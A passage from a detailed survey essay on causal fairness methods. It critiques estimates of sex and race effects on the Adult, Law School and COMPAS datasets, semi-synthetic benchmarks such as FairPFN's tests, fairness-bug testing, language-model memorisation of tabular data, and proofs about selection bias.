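Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, would forbid all six.

### Two estimates of the unfair effect

Nabi and Shpitser fitted a logistic regression for income and linear regressions for the other variables. In such a model, the unfair effect is

log(odds ratio) = d + s × t

where d is the direct effect of sex on the log odds of a high income, s is the effect of sex on marital status, and t is the effect of marital status on those log odds, including its effects through education and work.

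The odds ratio was 3.16, so a woman's odds of a high income would have been about three times as high if her sex and marital status had been what they would be for a man. For a woman with an 11% chance of a high income, the chance would rise to about 28%, close to the 31% for men.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018) point out in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* that this model treats marital status as a continuous quantity. The copy of Adult on Hugging Face has seven marital statuses. Unless Nabi and Shpitser merged them into two, their estimate depends on which numbers they gave to categories such as "divorced" and "widowed".

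Zhang, Wu and Wu learned their graph from the data with the PC algorithm. It works much like the Fast Causal Inference algorithm that Rho and colleagues used on COMPAS, but assumes no hidden common causes. They reduced every column to two values to keep the computation manageable. They also imposed an order in which sex, age, race and native country come first, education and marital status second, and everything else third. The direct effect of sex was 2.5 percentage points, and the effect through marital status was 17.5 points. Using a threshold of 5 points, which they attribute to British legislation of 1975, they found no direct discrimination but significant indirect discrimination against women. However, a direct effect of 2.5 points is not trivial when only about 11% of women have high incomes.

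Their data had 65,123 rows, although Adult has 48,842. The extra 16,281 rows exactly match the size of Adult's test file, so they may have loaded that file twice. Duplicated rows shouldn't change the estimates much, but they make weak associations look more statistically significant, and the PC algorithm uses significance tests to decide which links to keep.

Both studies attribute nearly all of the gap to the direct route and marital status together, though one reports an odds ratio and the other a pair of percentages.

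### What removing the effect costs

When Nabi and Shpitser constrained the odds ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. About three quarters of the people in Adult have incomes of $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right more often than the constrained model.

Accuracy fell so far because the constrained model uses only a person's sex, age and nationality. It averages over marital status, education and work because their recorded values come from a world where the unfair effect exists. A surgeon and a cleaner of the same sex, age and nationality therefore get the same prediction.

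Simply deleting the sex column left accuracy at 82%, but it also left the route through marital status open.

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2019), the published version of the 2018 paper, shows how to keep more information about each person than Nabi and Shpitser's method does. In a linear model, the unfair effect can be subtracted from a woman's ordinary prediction. Suppose the unfair routes lower women's incomes by $10,000. The average predicted income for women of a certain age and nationality is $30,000, but one woman's degree and job raise her prediction to $55,000. Chiappa's correction adds back the $10,000, giving her $65,000. Nabi and Shpitser's method would give her $40,000, the same as every other woman of her age and nationality.

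For Adult, Chiappa and Gillam used neural networks instead of linear equations. The method infers hidden factors from a person's record, then uses them to work out what the person's marital status would have been if they had been the other sex, and how that would have changed their education, work and income. This works only if the hidden factors are independent of sex, so after 5,000 training steps they added a penalty for any dependence.

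| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| 15,000 | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| 20,000 | 80.6% | 74.0% |

The small loss in the first row is misleading, because the hidden factor behind marital status still differed greatly between men and women at that stage of training. By 20,000 steps, the corrected predictions were no better than those of a dummy classifier. Chiappa and Gillam could not tell whether making the factors independent of sex necessarily destroys so much information or whether the problem came from their penalty. How much the correction worsens predictions in this experiment therefore depends heavily on when training stops.

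Zhang, Wu and Wu instead made the smallest changes to the probability of a high income, for each combination of its causes, that brought each unfair effect below 5 points. They then generated new training data. Predictors trained on these data were 80.5% accurate and had an effect through marital status of about 4 points. An older method that altered the other columns reduced the effect to 5 points in the training data, but the effect was still 17 points in predictions for new people, because their records had not been altered in the same way.

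Nabi and Shpitser make a similar objection to Zhang, Wu and Wu's method, which also leaves new people's records unchanged. This objection is weaker, because the method changes only how income depends on the other columns and leaves those columns unchanged in training too.

All these accuracies measure how often predictions match recorded income. If unfair causal paths lowered women's incomes, a fair prediction should differ from the record for some women, so part of the loss in accuracy would come from correcting that unfairness. To identify that part, researchers need to know the fair answers, which they can only simulate.

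### Marriage and the missing wives

The path through marital status can matter only if men and women differ in marital status. Among all American adults in 1994, they could not have differed much, because every legal marriage had one husband and one wife. But the 32,561 rows of Adult's training file include 13,193 husbands and only 1,568 wives, so nearly nine in ten of the spouses are men.

One cause is the filter on working hours, which removes wives without paid work. But most American wives had jobs in 1994, so it cannot alone explain a ratio of more than eight to one.

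The rule that everyone's adjusted gross income must exceed $100 may explain more of it, because most married couples file a joint tax return. If the survey recorded a couple's joint income on the husband's row and zero on the wife's, the rule would have removed the wife and kept the husband, with her earnings counted as his. Being male would then be associated with being married, and being married with a high income, even if no employer treated women differently. Part of the effect through marital status would therefore come from how the data were recorded and filtered.

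A second dataset fits this suspicion. Zhang, Wu and Wu applied their method to the 2001 Dutch census, with occupation as the outcome, and found that the effect of sex through marital status was only 0.1 points, while the direct effect was 22 points. A census should include both spouses, so we would expect the effect through marital status to be small. The comparison is loose because the outcome and the country are different.

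#### The relationship column

The relationship column, which records values such as "husband" and "wife", creates a further problem for estimating a direct effect. The usual formula compares men and women who have the same values of every mediator. If relationship is one of the mediators, this comparison requires men recorded as wives and women recorded as husbands, and the data has almost none. A fitted model can still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating.

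Nabi and Shpitser leave the column out, as do Binkytė and colleagues. This helps less than it should, because most people listed as married in this table are men. That may be one reason why deleting the sex column did not reduce the accuracy of Nabi and Shpitser's predictions.

#### Does marriage raise income, or income lead to marriage?

People with high incomes may be more likely to marry or stay married, and marriage may also affect what people earn. Zhang, Wu and Wu place marital status before income in their causal graphs, as do Binkytė and colleagues, so their algorithms could not have found an arrow from income to marital status.

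An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes because of a direct effect of sex, and marriage has no effect on income. In both sexes, 90% of people with high incomes marry, as do 30% of everyone else. The true direct effect is 20 percentage points, but an analyst who assumes that marriage affects income will estimate a direct effect of about 14 points and an effect through marriage of about 6.

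The effect of marriage may also differ between men and women. Binkytė and colleagues suggest that young married women earn less because of motherhood, while older married women have more time for their careers. The single figure t in the formula above cannot represent such differences.

### Education, occupation and hours

Nabi and Shpitser's graph has an arrow from marital status to education. Some people leave college to marry, but many finish their education first, and for them any influence must run from education to marital status. The direction matters to anyone who thinks income may fairly depend on education but not on marital status.

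Treating occupation as an acceptable mediator can hide discrimination. If a company promotes only men to management, the resulting difference in income passes through occupation and counts as fair. Adult's broad occupation categories can also make the direct effect of sex too large. "Exec-managerial" could cover both the head of a bank and the manager of a small office. If more of the bank heads are men, the income gap within the category will look like a direct effect of sex, whatever caused it.

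Weekly hours raise similar questions, since some women work part-time by choice and others because nobody offers them full-time work. In an extreme case, the filter on working hours can hide hiring discrimination entirely. Suppose employers reject half of all female applicants at random, hire every man, and pay everyone they hire equally. If the rejected women remain unemployed, the table excludes them, and the estimated direct effect of sex on income is zero.

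### Graphs learned from the data

Researchers who don't trust their own assumptions about the causal graph can use an algorithm to find it. Binkytė and colleagues tried four on Adult: PC, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) and SBCN. GES looks for the graph that best balances fit and simplicity. SBCN links particular values, such as "unmarried" and "low income", rather than whole columns. They used age, sex, education, marital status, type of employer, weekly hours and income, and imposed a rough order on these variables.

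Only SBCN produced an arrow from sex to income, so the direct effect was zero under the other three graphs. Zhang, Wu and Wu had found this arrow with PC, using the same software and significance threshold, but their data had more columns and rows, and only two values in each column. Whether Adult shows a direct effect of sex can therefore depend on how a researcher prepares the data.

PC, FCI and GES all linked sex with age but could not determine the direction of the arrow. The link presumably comes from how people were selected for the dataset, since neither causes the other. Binkytė and colleagues calculated the effects for both directions. In the GES graph, the total effect of sex was 19.6 points with age as a mediator and 15.7 points with age as a confounder.

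Treating age as a confounder is the more defensible choice, but even then the algorithms disagree about what is unfair:

| Graph, with age as a confounder | Direct effect | Unfair indirect effect | Acceptable indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC and FCI | 0 | −0.3 points | 13.2 points |
| GES | 0 | 11.9 points | 0 |

Under the PC and FCI graph, almost all of the effect of sex on income is acceptable because it passes through education. Under the GES graph, all of it is unfair because it passes through marital status alone. The results differ mainly because the PC and FCI graph has an arrow from sex to education and the GES graph does not. The classification rule widens the difference, because Binkytė and colleagues count a route through both education and marital status as acceptable, while Zhang, Wu and Wu would call it unfair.

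If age is a mediator instead, the unfair indirect effect under the PC and FCI graph can reach 18.4 points. Binkytė and colleagues then count the path from sex through age to income as unfair, although an employer cannot treat a woman unfairly by changing her age.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness*, argue that people should supply the causal graph, because the PC algorithm may be unsuitable for biased data. But if employers pay women less, that is a real causal influence, and an algorithm could in principle find it. The wives and unemployed women missing from the data are a more serious problem, because their absence creates associations that no arrow between the recorded variables correctly explains. An expert who draws the graph from general knowledge of the labour market can miss this problem too.

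Later work gives little reason to think that better algorithms will settle which causal graph is correct. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) judged PC, GES and a third algorithm by how often their graphs generated realistic data, and found that success varied considerably between datasets. Even a high success rate would not show that a graph's causal arrows point the right way, since different graphs can generate the same data.

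Another approach is to ask a language model for the graph. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an Alzheimer's disease dataset that has an accepted reference graph, giving the model the names and descriptions of the variables but no data. The paper's method, which combines several complete graphs, recovered more of the correct structure on average than two simpler ways of prompting the model. But in all five runs it led to the wrong conclusion about whether sex affected a cognitive test score, usually because it left out every arrow from sex. Across the three methods, 12 of 15 runs led to the wrong conclusion.

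The language model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may do much better. The experiment still shows that a graph can be mostly right but wrong about the one path that matters for fairness. Nobody has a reference graph for Adult that could be used to find such a mistake.

### Race

These studies estimate the effect of sex but not of race. Zhang, Wu and Wu include race only as a background variable, and Nabi and Shpitser leave it out.

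Replacing sex with race in the same graph would not be enough to estimate the effect of race on income. Nabi and Shpitser argue that confounding is not a concern for sex because sex is random at conception. Elsewhere they describe race as random too, but family wealth is a possible confounder for race, as it is in the Law School data. Adult records nothing about parents, so an analyst who finds that race affects income through education cannot tell how much of the effect comes from how schools treated black children and how much from differences in family wealth.

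### What an estimate could mean for pay

Nabi and Shpitser propose defining the wage gap as the effect of sex on salary along inappropriate causal paths. This definition is reasonable, but the Adult dataset is unsuitable for it because it has no data on employers, job offers or wage rates.

A large direct effect could appear even if every employer paid men and women equally for the same job. Suppose one company pays all its clerks $60,000 and another pays all its clerks $40,000. If 70% of male clerks and 40% of female clerks work for the first company, the share with a high income will be 30 percentage points larger among men than among women with the same recorded occupation, hours and education. The first company may discriminate in hiring, or fewer women may have applied there.

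The estimate can just as easily miss unequal pay. A company that pays men $45,000 and women $35,000 for identical work would add nothing to the estimated effect of sex, because both salaries are below the $50,000 cut-off.

Investment income also makes the income variable a less direct measure of pay. Chiappa and Gillam report that adding the columns for capital gains and losses would raise accuracy from 82.9% to 84.7%.

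The estimates are more relevant to the bank that Nabi and Shpitser imagine, which wants to know how a model trained on this table would treat men and women who apply for loans. A path-specific effect on the model's predictions addresses that question, but the bank would still have to assume that its applicants resemble the people in Adult, where husbands outnumber wives by more than eight to one. An effect of sex on income in this table can at most suggest where to look for pay discrimination, for example in how employers treat married women. An investigator would then need a company's payroll records, or an experiment that sends employers matched applications from men and women.

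## Scoring methods against simulated counterfactuals

Researchers can check income predictions against the incomes recorded in Adult, but they can't check estimates of what a woman's income would have been had she been a man, because the table records each person with only one sex. The same problem arises in medicine, where each patient either takes a drug or doesn't. *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024), a large comparison of methods for estimating individual effects, points out that procedures for judging these methods face the same difficulty as the methods. Medical researchers can at least measure a drug's average effect by assigning it at random, but researchers can't randomly assign race to law students.

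Many researchers therefore simulate the missing counterfactuals. In a *semi-synthetic benchmark*, they fit a causal model to real data, use it to generate counterfactuals, and treat these as correct when they score other methods.

### How a semi-synthetic benchmark works

Suppose a table contains four students, two in each group, and their scores on an entrance test. A researcher builds the benchmark as follows.

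1. Choose a causal graph. Here group membership, A, influences the test score, W.
2. Fit an equation to each variable. The average score is 38 in group 0 and 30 in group 1, so W = 38 − 8A + ε.
3. Compute the counterfactuals by abduction, action and prediction. Here that means recovering each student's noise, ε, by subtracting the group's average from the student's score, then switching A and regenerating the table.
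4. Run the method under test on both tables and compare its predictions for each student.

| Student | Group | Score | Noise | Score in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 34 | −4 | 26 |
| Ben | 0 | 42 | +4 | 34 |
| Cal | 1 | 26 | −4 | 34 |
| Dee | 1 | 34 | +4 | 42 |

Two predictors estimate each student's chance of passing an exam. The first uses the student's test score as the percentage, so Dee has a 34% chance. The second starts every student at 34% and adds the difference between the student's score and the group average, which gives Dee 38%. When the students change groups, the first predictor's forecast changes by 8 points for everyone and the second's doesn't change, so the second scores better on this test.

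But an equation with the noise reversed in group 1, W = 30 − ε, fits the scores equally well, as in the invented court example. Dee's noise is now −4, so her score in group 0 would have been 34. Under this equation, the first predictor's forecast changes by 16 points for Ben and Cal and not at all for Ann and Dee, an average of 8. The second predictor's forecast changes by 8 points for everyone. The two predictors now tie, although the students' records and the predictors have not changed.

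A good score therefore shows only that a method works if the benchmark's causal model is true. Kusner and colleagues' fairness check has the same limit.

### FairPFN's training and tests

Robertson and colleagues used simulated data to train and test FairPFN, a model that works without a causal graph. For training, they generated small neural networks with random connections and used each as a structural causal model. Each network first produced a table with a sensitive attribute, other columns and a yes-or-no outcome. The researchers then cut the attribute's outgoing connections and ran the network again to get the outcomes without the attribute's influence. FairPFN learned to predict these second outcomes from the first table. Training took about three days on one graphics card, and users don't have to retrain the model for a new dataset.

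Robertson and colleagues first tested FairPFN and competing methods on 600 artificial datasets of six kinds. They had written the equations that generated the data, so they knew the correct counterfactuals exactly. On 40% of the datasets, no competing method did better than FairPFN on fairness or accuracy without doing worse on the other. The protected attribute's effect on FairPFN's predictions was usually close to zero, but in some datasets, mostly those with fewer than 250 rows, it reached 0.2 in either direction. That is 20 percentage points, about as large as the whole income gap between men and women in Adult.

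For Law School and Adult, the researchers chose causal graphs, with race as the sensitive attribute. The software package DoWhy then fitted the equations, estimated the noise and generated the counterfactual tables. They compared FairPFN with seven other methods:

| Method | How it predicts | Uses the benchmark's causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | Uses every column, including race | No |
| Unaware | Averages the predictions for the person's own race and the other race, leaving the other columns unchanged | No |
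| Constant | Gives everyone the most common outcome | No |
| Random | Guesses | No |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Trains a predictor to approach demographic parity | No |
| Counterfactually fair predictor | Uses the noise and anything race does not influence | Yes |
| Counterfactual average | Averages the predictions for the actual and counterfactual records | Yes |

The average effect of race on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01 on both the Law School and Adult datasets, and its accuracy was close to that of the Unfair predictor. When race changed, no individual's predicted probability changed by more than 0.05 on Law School or 0.2 on Adult.

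In the Law School graph nothing influences race, so the average effect of race equals the gap between the groups' average predictions, provided the fitted model reproduces both groups accurately. That gap can be calculated without a simulation. In the example above, the first predictor has an average effect of 8 points under both equations because the group averages are 38 and 30. The low average effect for Law School is therefore mainly evidence that FairPFN came close to demographic parity.

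Changes in individual predictions depend on the simulated counterfactuals, and they can reveal differences that the average hides. Random guessing has an average effect near zero, but it gives the same person different predictions in the two worlds. Exponentiated gradient reduction did about as badly as random guessing on this measure.

Some of the competing methods are certain to look fair. The constant predictor always gives the same answer. The counterfactual average uses the same two records whichever race a person starts with, so its answer doesn't change with race either, as long as the simulator can reverse its own changes. FairPFN came close to these methods on fairness without access to the simulated counterfactuals, and it remained accurate. As a side effect, its Law School predictions were more strongly associated with sex than those of the Unfair predictor, since the user can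 select only one attribute whose influence it removes.

### Are the causal graphs widely agreed upon?

In a 2024 workshop version of the paper, Robertson and colleagues call the causal graphs for the two datasets "widely agreed upon in the causal fairness community". They show the graphs in a figure but do not justify any of the arrows.

Robertson and colleagues are more open about their choices in the 2025 version. They explain in the appendix that their Law School graph adds two arrows to the one Kusner and colleagues used, from college grades to LSAT scores and from LSAT scores to first-year grades. They reason that these arrows match the order of events and make the scenario more realistic. This is sensible, but it means they disagree with the best-known graph for this dataset. For Adult, they still cite a "widely accepted causal model" as one reason for using a dataset that they admit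 has serious flaws. But the studies of Adult described earlier disagree about several arrows, including the one between marital status and education.

Causal discovery algorithms don't identify a single causal graph for these datasets. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, one algorithm left 32 possible graphs for Adult, and others left up to 16 for COMPAS and 18 for Law School. Researchers may reuse a published graph to make their results comparable with earlier ones, so a graph's popularity is weak evidence that it is correct.

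The two added arrows could change the counterfactuals because both versions of the paper used tree-based models, which can represent curves and interactions. If the equations were linear, the arrows would make no difference, as in the earlier tutoring example.

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Models fitted to the real data | Random forests | The best of several tree-based models, chosen automatically |
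| Largest individual change, Law School | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Largest individual change, Adult | 0.75 | 0.2 in the text, 0.75 in an appendix caption |

Both FairPFN and the simulator changed between versions, so the improvement on Law School could come from either. The 0.75 in the newer appendix may be left over from the earlier paper, which has a nearly identical caption.

Adult was also an easy test of fairness in the 2024 version, because the average effect of race on the Unfair predictor was only 0.03, which left little for FairPFN to remove. FairPFN reduced the effect to below 0.01, but the counterfactually fair predictor was both fairer and more accurate.

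### How a benchmark can favour a method

Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, show how much the choice of simulator can affect a comparison of methods. They investigated why a neural network called TARNet had repeatedly beaten a tree-based method called causal forest on a popular benchmark. The benchmark uses the real characteristics of premature babies from a medical trial, but generates the outcomes with formulas.

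The benchmark uses an exponential formula for untreated babies' outcomes and a linear one for treated babies' outcomes. This suits methods like TARNet, which estimate each outcome separately and subtract. Causal forest estimates the difference directly, which is hard when the two formulas differ so much. When Curth and van der Schaar changed the formula for treated babies so that treatment added a simple linear amount to the untreated outcome, causal forest did best throughout.

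A second benchmark, from a 2016 competition, favoured tree-based methods instead. Its organisers had reduced 27 numerical columns to two values each before generating outcomes from them, and tree-based methods easily find the cut-offs between those values. When Curth and van der Schaar gave the neural networks the reduced columns too, the networks improved substantially, while the random forests did no better.

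They suggest generating benchmarks with flexible models instead of handwritten formulas, but expect these to favour methods that resemble the generator. The FairPFN tests carry a similar risk, because FairPFN's training data and the Law School counterfactuals used to score it both have additive noise and a sensitive attribute that nothing influences. Robertson and colleagues found that FairPFN behaves like an ordinary predictor when something does influence the attribute. If family wealth is a confounder for race among real law students, FairPFN could fail on them and still do well on a benchmark that leaves wealth out.

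The best argument for simulation is that researchers have no other way to know the right answers. Curth and van der Schaar mention one partial exception, a dataset that uses one twin's outcome as the other's counterfactual, but a twin cannot show how a defendant's life would have gone with a different race. Simulations can also rule methods out, because a method that fails when all its assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed when they don't. For example, simulations showed that FairPFN has trouble with small tables and with attributes that have causes.

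This argument justifies using simulations, but not relying on a single one. Curth and van der Schaar recommend varying the simulation from the most to the least favourable conditions for a new method. For Law School, researchers could add a hidden factor related to race, gradually make it stronger, and report how strong it is when the method stops working.

### Searching for fairness bugs

Software testers look for *fairness bugs*, pairs of records that differ only in the sensitive attribute but get different predictions. They can confirm a bug by running the program on both records, so they don't need a causal model or the missing answers about what would have happened to a person.

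Adult's columns allow 4.8 billion combinations, so it is hard to know which records to try. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) uses a causal graph to guide the search. Its tool, CausalFT, learns the graph from the training data and finds the column that the sensitive attribute has the strongest direct effect on. For race in Law School, this is the LSAT score. CausalFT then starts from pairs of records that can differ in both the sensitive attribute and this column, and randomly changes the other columns. Finally, it searches the real test data for partner records that differ only in the sensitive attribute, so that every reported bug meets the strict definition.

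Du and Chen combined CausalFT with six existing search programs and tested it on eight datasets, including COMPAS, Adult and Law School. They used four kinds of predictor and three measures of unfairness, for a total of 1,296 comparisons. CausalFT improved the search in 93% of them. In 64% of cases, it also beat a method that chose the extra column by correlation, and in another 34% the results were similar.

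CausalFT's improvements were often small. In tests of a six-layer neural network with sex as the attribute, using CausalFT with a search program called EIDIG raised the share of generated records that revealed bugs from 38.1% to 39.4% on COMPAS and from 34.8% to 35.6% on Law School, but lowered it from 33.3% to 31.6% on Adult. These percentages don't show how often the network would treat real people differently, because the programs deliberately search for records that reveal bugs.

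A fairness bug shows that the attribute directly affects the program's output, but the test misses indirect effects. The first predictor in the four-student example has no fairness bugs, because it never uses group membership, yet its forecasts change by 8 points when the simulated students change groups. A pair can also include an implausible record, such as a man recorded as a wife in Adult, because Du and Chen do not restrict how the sensitive attribute combines with other columns.

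CausalFT's success doesn't show that its graph is correct. In the graph for Adult, age influences marital status, which in turn influences sex. This is absurd as a causal claim, though the link may still help the program find useful records. Du and Chen call their graphs reliable because an average of only 1.6 arrows differed when they resampled the data, compared with 2.1 and 2.6 for two other algorithms. But resampling would not remove a false association caused by the missing wives in Adult, because those wives would be missing from every sample.

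### Testing fairness advice on altered datasets

*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* tests common advice, such as deleting the sex column, rather than a particular predictor. It examines whether advice that works on a dataset also works on slightly different versions of it.

The researchers first ran causal discovery algorithms and listed every causal graph that each algorithm did not rule out. For each graph, they fitted equations with 1,000 slightly different sets of weights and used them to generate new datasets, keeping only rows that resembled the real data. A search program then looked for two similar datasets on which following the same advice had opposite results.

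The paper measures unfairness as the gap between groups in how often a predictor correctly identifies people with a favourable outcome. On the real data, deleting the sensitive attribute reduced this gap by 9 percentage points for sex in Adult, 5 for race in COMPAS and 3 for sex in Law School. The text reports that deleting sex from the generated versions of Adult reduced the gap by 13 points in one case and increased it by 9 in another. The paper's table gives different figures, such as a 6-point decrease and a 6-point increase for decision trees.

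The researchers' claim that causal relationships in the data explain such reversals is doubtful. With flexible enough equations, any graph that an algorithm does not rule out could reproduce the original table, so deleting a column would have the same result whichever graph generated the data. The reversals must therefore come largely from imperfectly fitting equations or from the varied weights, and some pairs of tables came from the same graph with different weights. Some of the graphs are also implausible. One for Adult has an arrow from occupation to sex, which the researchers defend by saying that occupation shapes how society perceives gender.

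They also tested a *distribution shift*, a change in the population between training and use. They changed how common the favourable outcome was, citing a rise from 30% to 39% in the share of Americans with incomes above $50,000 between the 2015 and 2016 census data. With logistic regression, the results of deleting the sensitive attribute ranged as follows:

| Dataset | Attribute deleted | Change in the gap, in percentage points |
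|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | −26 to +24 |
| COMPAS | Race | −2 to +9 |
| Law School | Sex | +1 to +3 |

Two methods that adjust predictions after training were no more dependable. One, which sets a different cut-off for each group, gave consistent results in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and algorithm, and the other did so in 2 of 15.

These are worst cases from a search for contradictions, so they don't show how often the advice fails. The models also assume no hidden confounders. Even so, the experiment gives a reason to distrust a fairness result from a single version of Adult, since modest changes to the table can reverse it.

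### Language models that have already seen Adult

A benchmark is also less informative if a model saw the data during training. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the first rows of well-known datasets and asked for the next ones. Both models could reproduce the opening rows of Adult, which often appear in online programming examples. The researchers found no evidence that either model had memorised rows from elsewhere in the table.

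The researchers then tested how well the models predicted income from 20 examples. GPT-4 was 81% accurate on Adult, both in its original format and with some digits altered. Renaming the columns and categories lowered its accuracy to 79%. On a newer income dataset that the model showed no sign of having memorised, the same changes lowered accuracy from 78% to 77%. Memorisation therefore seems to have inflated GPT-4's accuracy on Adult only slightly, if at all. The effect was much clearer on a table of *Titanic* passengers, where accuracy fell from 96% to 82% when the researchers altered digits and disguised names.

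In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) used a more sensitive test, in which they hid about a fifth of the columns in a row and asked the model to choose the right values from five options. All six models in their final list did significantly better than chance on Adult, although models given the older tests had not reproduced any rows or values.

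Silvestri and colleagues count any such result as contamination, which is an easy standard to meet. A model that has learned that husbands are usually men could beat random guessing on some Adult rows without having seen the dataset. They acknowledge that beating random guessing is weaker evidence than beating a method that uses the frequency of each value. They also did not measure how much prior knowledge improves a model's predictions.

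Removing exact copies from the training data may not solve the problem. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) examines Tabula-8B, a language model trained on millions of tables. It reports complete overlap between training and test data in some of the model's best results, and warns that the same records can reappear under different column names. Adult and Law School circulate in several versions, so a filter for one version could miss another.

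Neither Bordt and colleagues nor Silvestri and colleagues tested COMPAS or Law School. FairPFN avoids this contamination because it was trained only on artificial tables. The risk is greater when researchers ask a language model to supply the causal graph. The model may have been trained on papers that describe a graph for the same dataset, so its agreement with a published graph would not be independent evidence that the graph is correct.

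## What proofs say about selected samples and equal group outcomes

Several proofs published since 2022 limit what anyone can conclude from COMPAS, Adult and Law School. Unlike a simulation, which shows how a method behaves only under the simulated causal models, a proof covers every model that meets its assumptions. One set of proofs concerns how people came to be included in the datasets.

### When men would have to resemble the women in the table

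Most of the causal models fitted to these datasets assume that people's background factors are independent of the sensitive attribute, and that the attribute has no confounders. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, show how much this implies. Under these assumptions, the grades a student would have had as a woman depend only on background factors, which have the same distribution among men and women. So if the men in the table had been women, their grades would have had the same distribution as those of the women in the table. This property is called *ignorability*:

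X(a) is independent of A, for every value a

X(a) is the record a person would have had with attribute a. Randomised trials produce ignorability by design, because chance decides who gets the drug. The untreated patients would therefore, on average, have looked like the treated ones if they had taken the drug.

Birth sex is close to random in a whole population, so Fawkes and colleagues accept ignorability there, but it can fail when a dataset contains only part of the population. For Law School, ignorability implies that every man in the data would still have gone to college and taken the LSAT if he had been born female. They point out that most men at college in the 1950s would almost certainly not have been there if they had been women.

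Let S = 1 for people in the dataset, and let S(a) be the value of S that a person would have had with attribute a. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can give the right counterfactuals only if ignorability still holds among people with S = 1. This is equivalent to requiring, for every kind of person x,

P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

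Being born the other sex may change people's chances of entering the dataset, but it has to multiply everyone's chance by the same number.

Here is an invented case that violates the condition. Half of all men and half of all women would make strong law students. Among men, 20% apply, whether strong or weak, while 20% of strong women and 5% of weak women apply.

| | Strong applicants | Weak applicants | Share of applicants who are strong |
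|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 women | 100 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 80% |

Sex has no effect on strength here, so half of the male applicants would still have been strong if they had been women. A model with independent background factors, fitted to the applicants, implies that 80% of them would have been strong, because it wrongly treats the 30-point gap between male and female applicants as an effect of sex. Women apply at 12.5% overall and men at 20%, so the condition requires that being a woman multiply everyone's chance of applying by 0.625, but it leaves a strong person's chance unchanged and multiplies a weak person's by 0.25.

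A correction based on this model would hurt the women it is supposed to protect. A residual predictor subtracts the average for the applicant's sex, so if strength counts as 1 and weakness as 0, a strong man gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and an equally strong woman gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Whatever discouraged weak women from applying raised the average that is subtracted from her score.

Fawkes and colleagues give a similar example of a student with a disability that halves the time they can study. Anyone who reaches law school despite this is probably exceptional, but the model's counterfactual for them is an average applicant without the disability. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on counterfactual fairness, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He assumes that the disability never improves anyone's grades. If a disabled candidate and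 a non-disabled candidate have the same grades, the disabled candidate would therefore have done at least as well as the other if neither had been disabled. A predictor that gives weight to a person's grades both with and without the disability will rank the disabled candidate at least as high.

Silva defends the definition well, but sets the direction of the disability's effect in the model by hand. A researcher who estimates the effect from enrolled students may find no effect, or even a benefit. Silva also correctly points out that the definition of counterfactual fairness does not require an attribute without confounders, but the usual Law School models assume one.

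### Testing the condition on real datasets

Nobody can observe who would have applied with a different sex, so Fawkes and colleagues derive a weaker test. If their condition holds, a woman's chance of being in the dataset equals the chance she would have had as a man, multiplied by the ratio of women's overall inclusion rate to men's. Because no probability exceeds 1, her chance can't exceed that ratio. If even one kind of woman has a higher chance, that rules out every model with independent background factors and no confounders.

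Fawkes and colleagues estimated the ratio for sex by comparing each dataset with the national population. For Adult it is 0.475. But any woman in the source data who met the conditions on hours, income and so on had a chance of 1 of being included, so Adult fails. Fawkes and colleagues call the source a census. It is a survey, but their argument still works if one treats its representative sample as the population. So the path-specific effects that Nabi and Shpitser, and later Chiappa, estimated on Adult lack the conditions that would guarantee their identification.

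For Law School, the ratio is 0.789 in the appendix's working, although the paper's main table prints 0.753. Fawkes and colleagues do not identify any kind of woman whose chance of being in the data is higher than the ratio, so they have not shown that the condition is false for Law School. This is not evidence that the condition is true, because the test can miss a false one. In the invented example, the condition is false, but the test finds nothing wrong because the ratio is 0.625 and no woman's chance of applying is above 0.2. Fawkes and colleagues think the condition is implausible for Law School because the decision to apply depends on grades and LSAT scores. The schools then chose among the applicants, which added further selection. When the 2017 model shows that changing a student's sex barely changes their record, this could be because sex has little effect or because selection has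 hidden its effect.

They did not test COMPAS. About 19% of its defendants are women, so the ratio would be roughly 0.23 if half of the county's residents were women. Most people who enter the county jail answer the questionnaire, so women booked there on a felony charge probably had a higher chance of entering the dataset than about 23%. If so, models of sex in COMPAS fail too.

Fawkes and colleagues leave race out because they don't believe ignorability holds for it even in the general population, since race is associated with family background. Most of the COMPAS and Law School results concern race, so they rely on an assumption that is less plausible even before selection. A researcher could let the background factors depend on race, but the data do not show what form that dependence should take.

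### Is counterfactual fairness the same as demographic parity?

Fawkes and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions of independent background factors and no confounders, a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to a model satisfies demographic parity in the data that the model fits. They conclude that researchers who use such a model on a selected sample will often get only demographic parity. In the example above, a predictor that just reports strength is truly counterfactually fair, but it violates demographic parity because it favours 80% of the women and 50% of the men.

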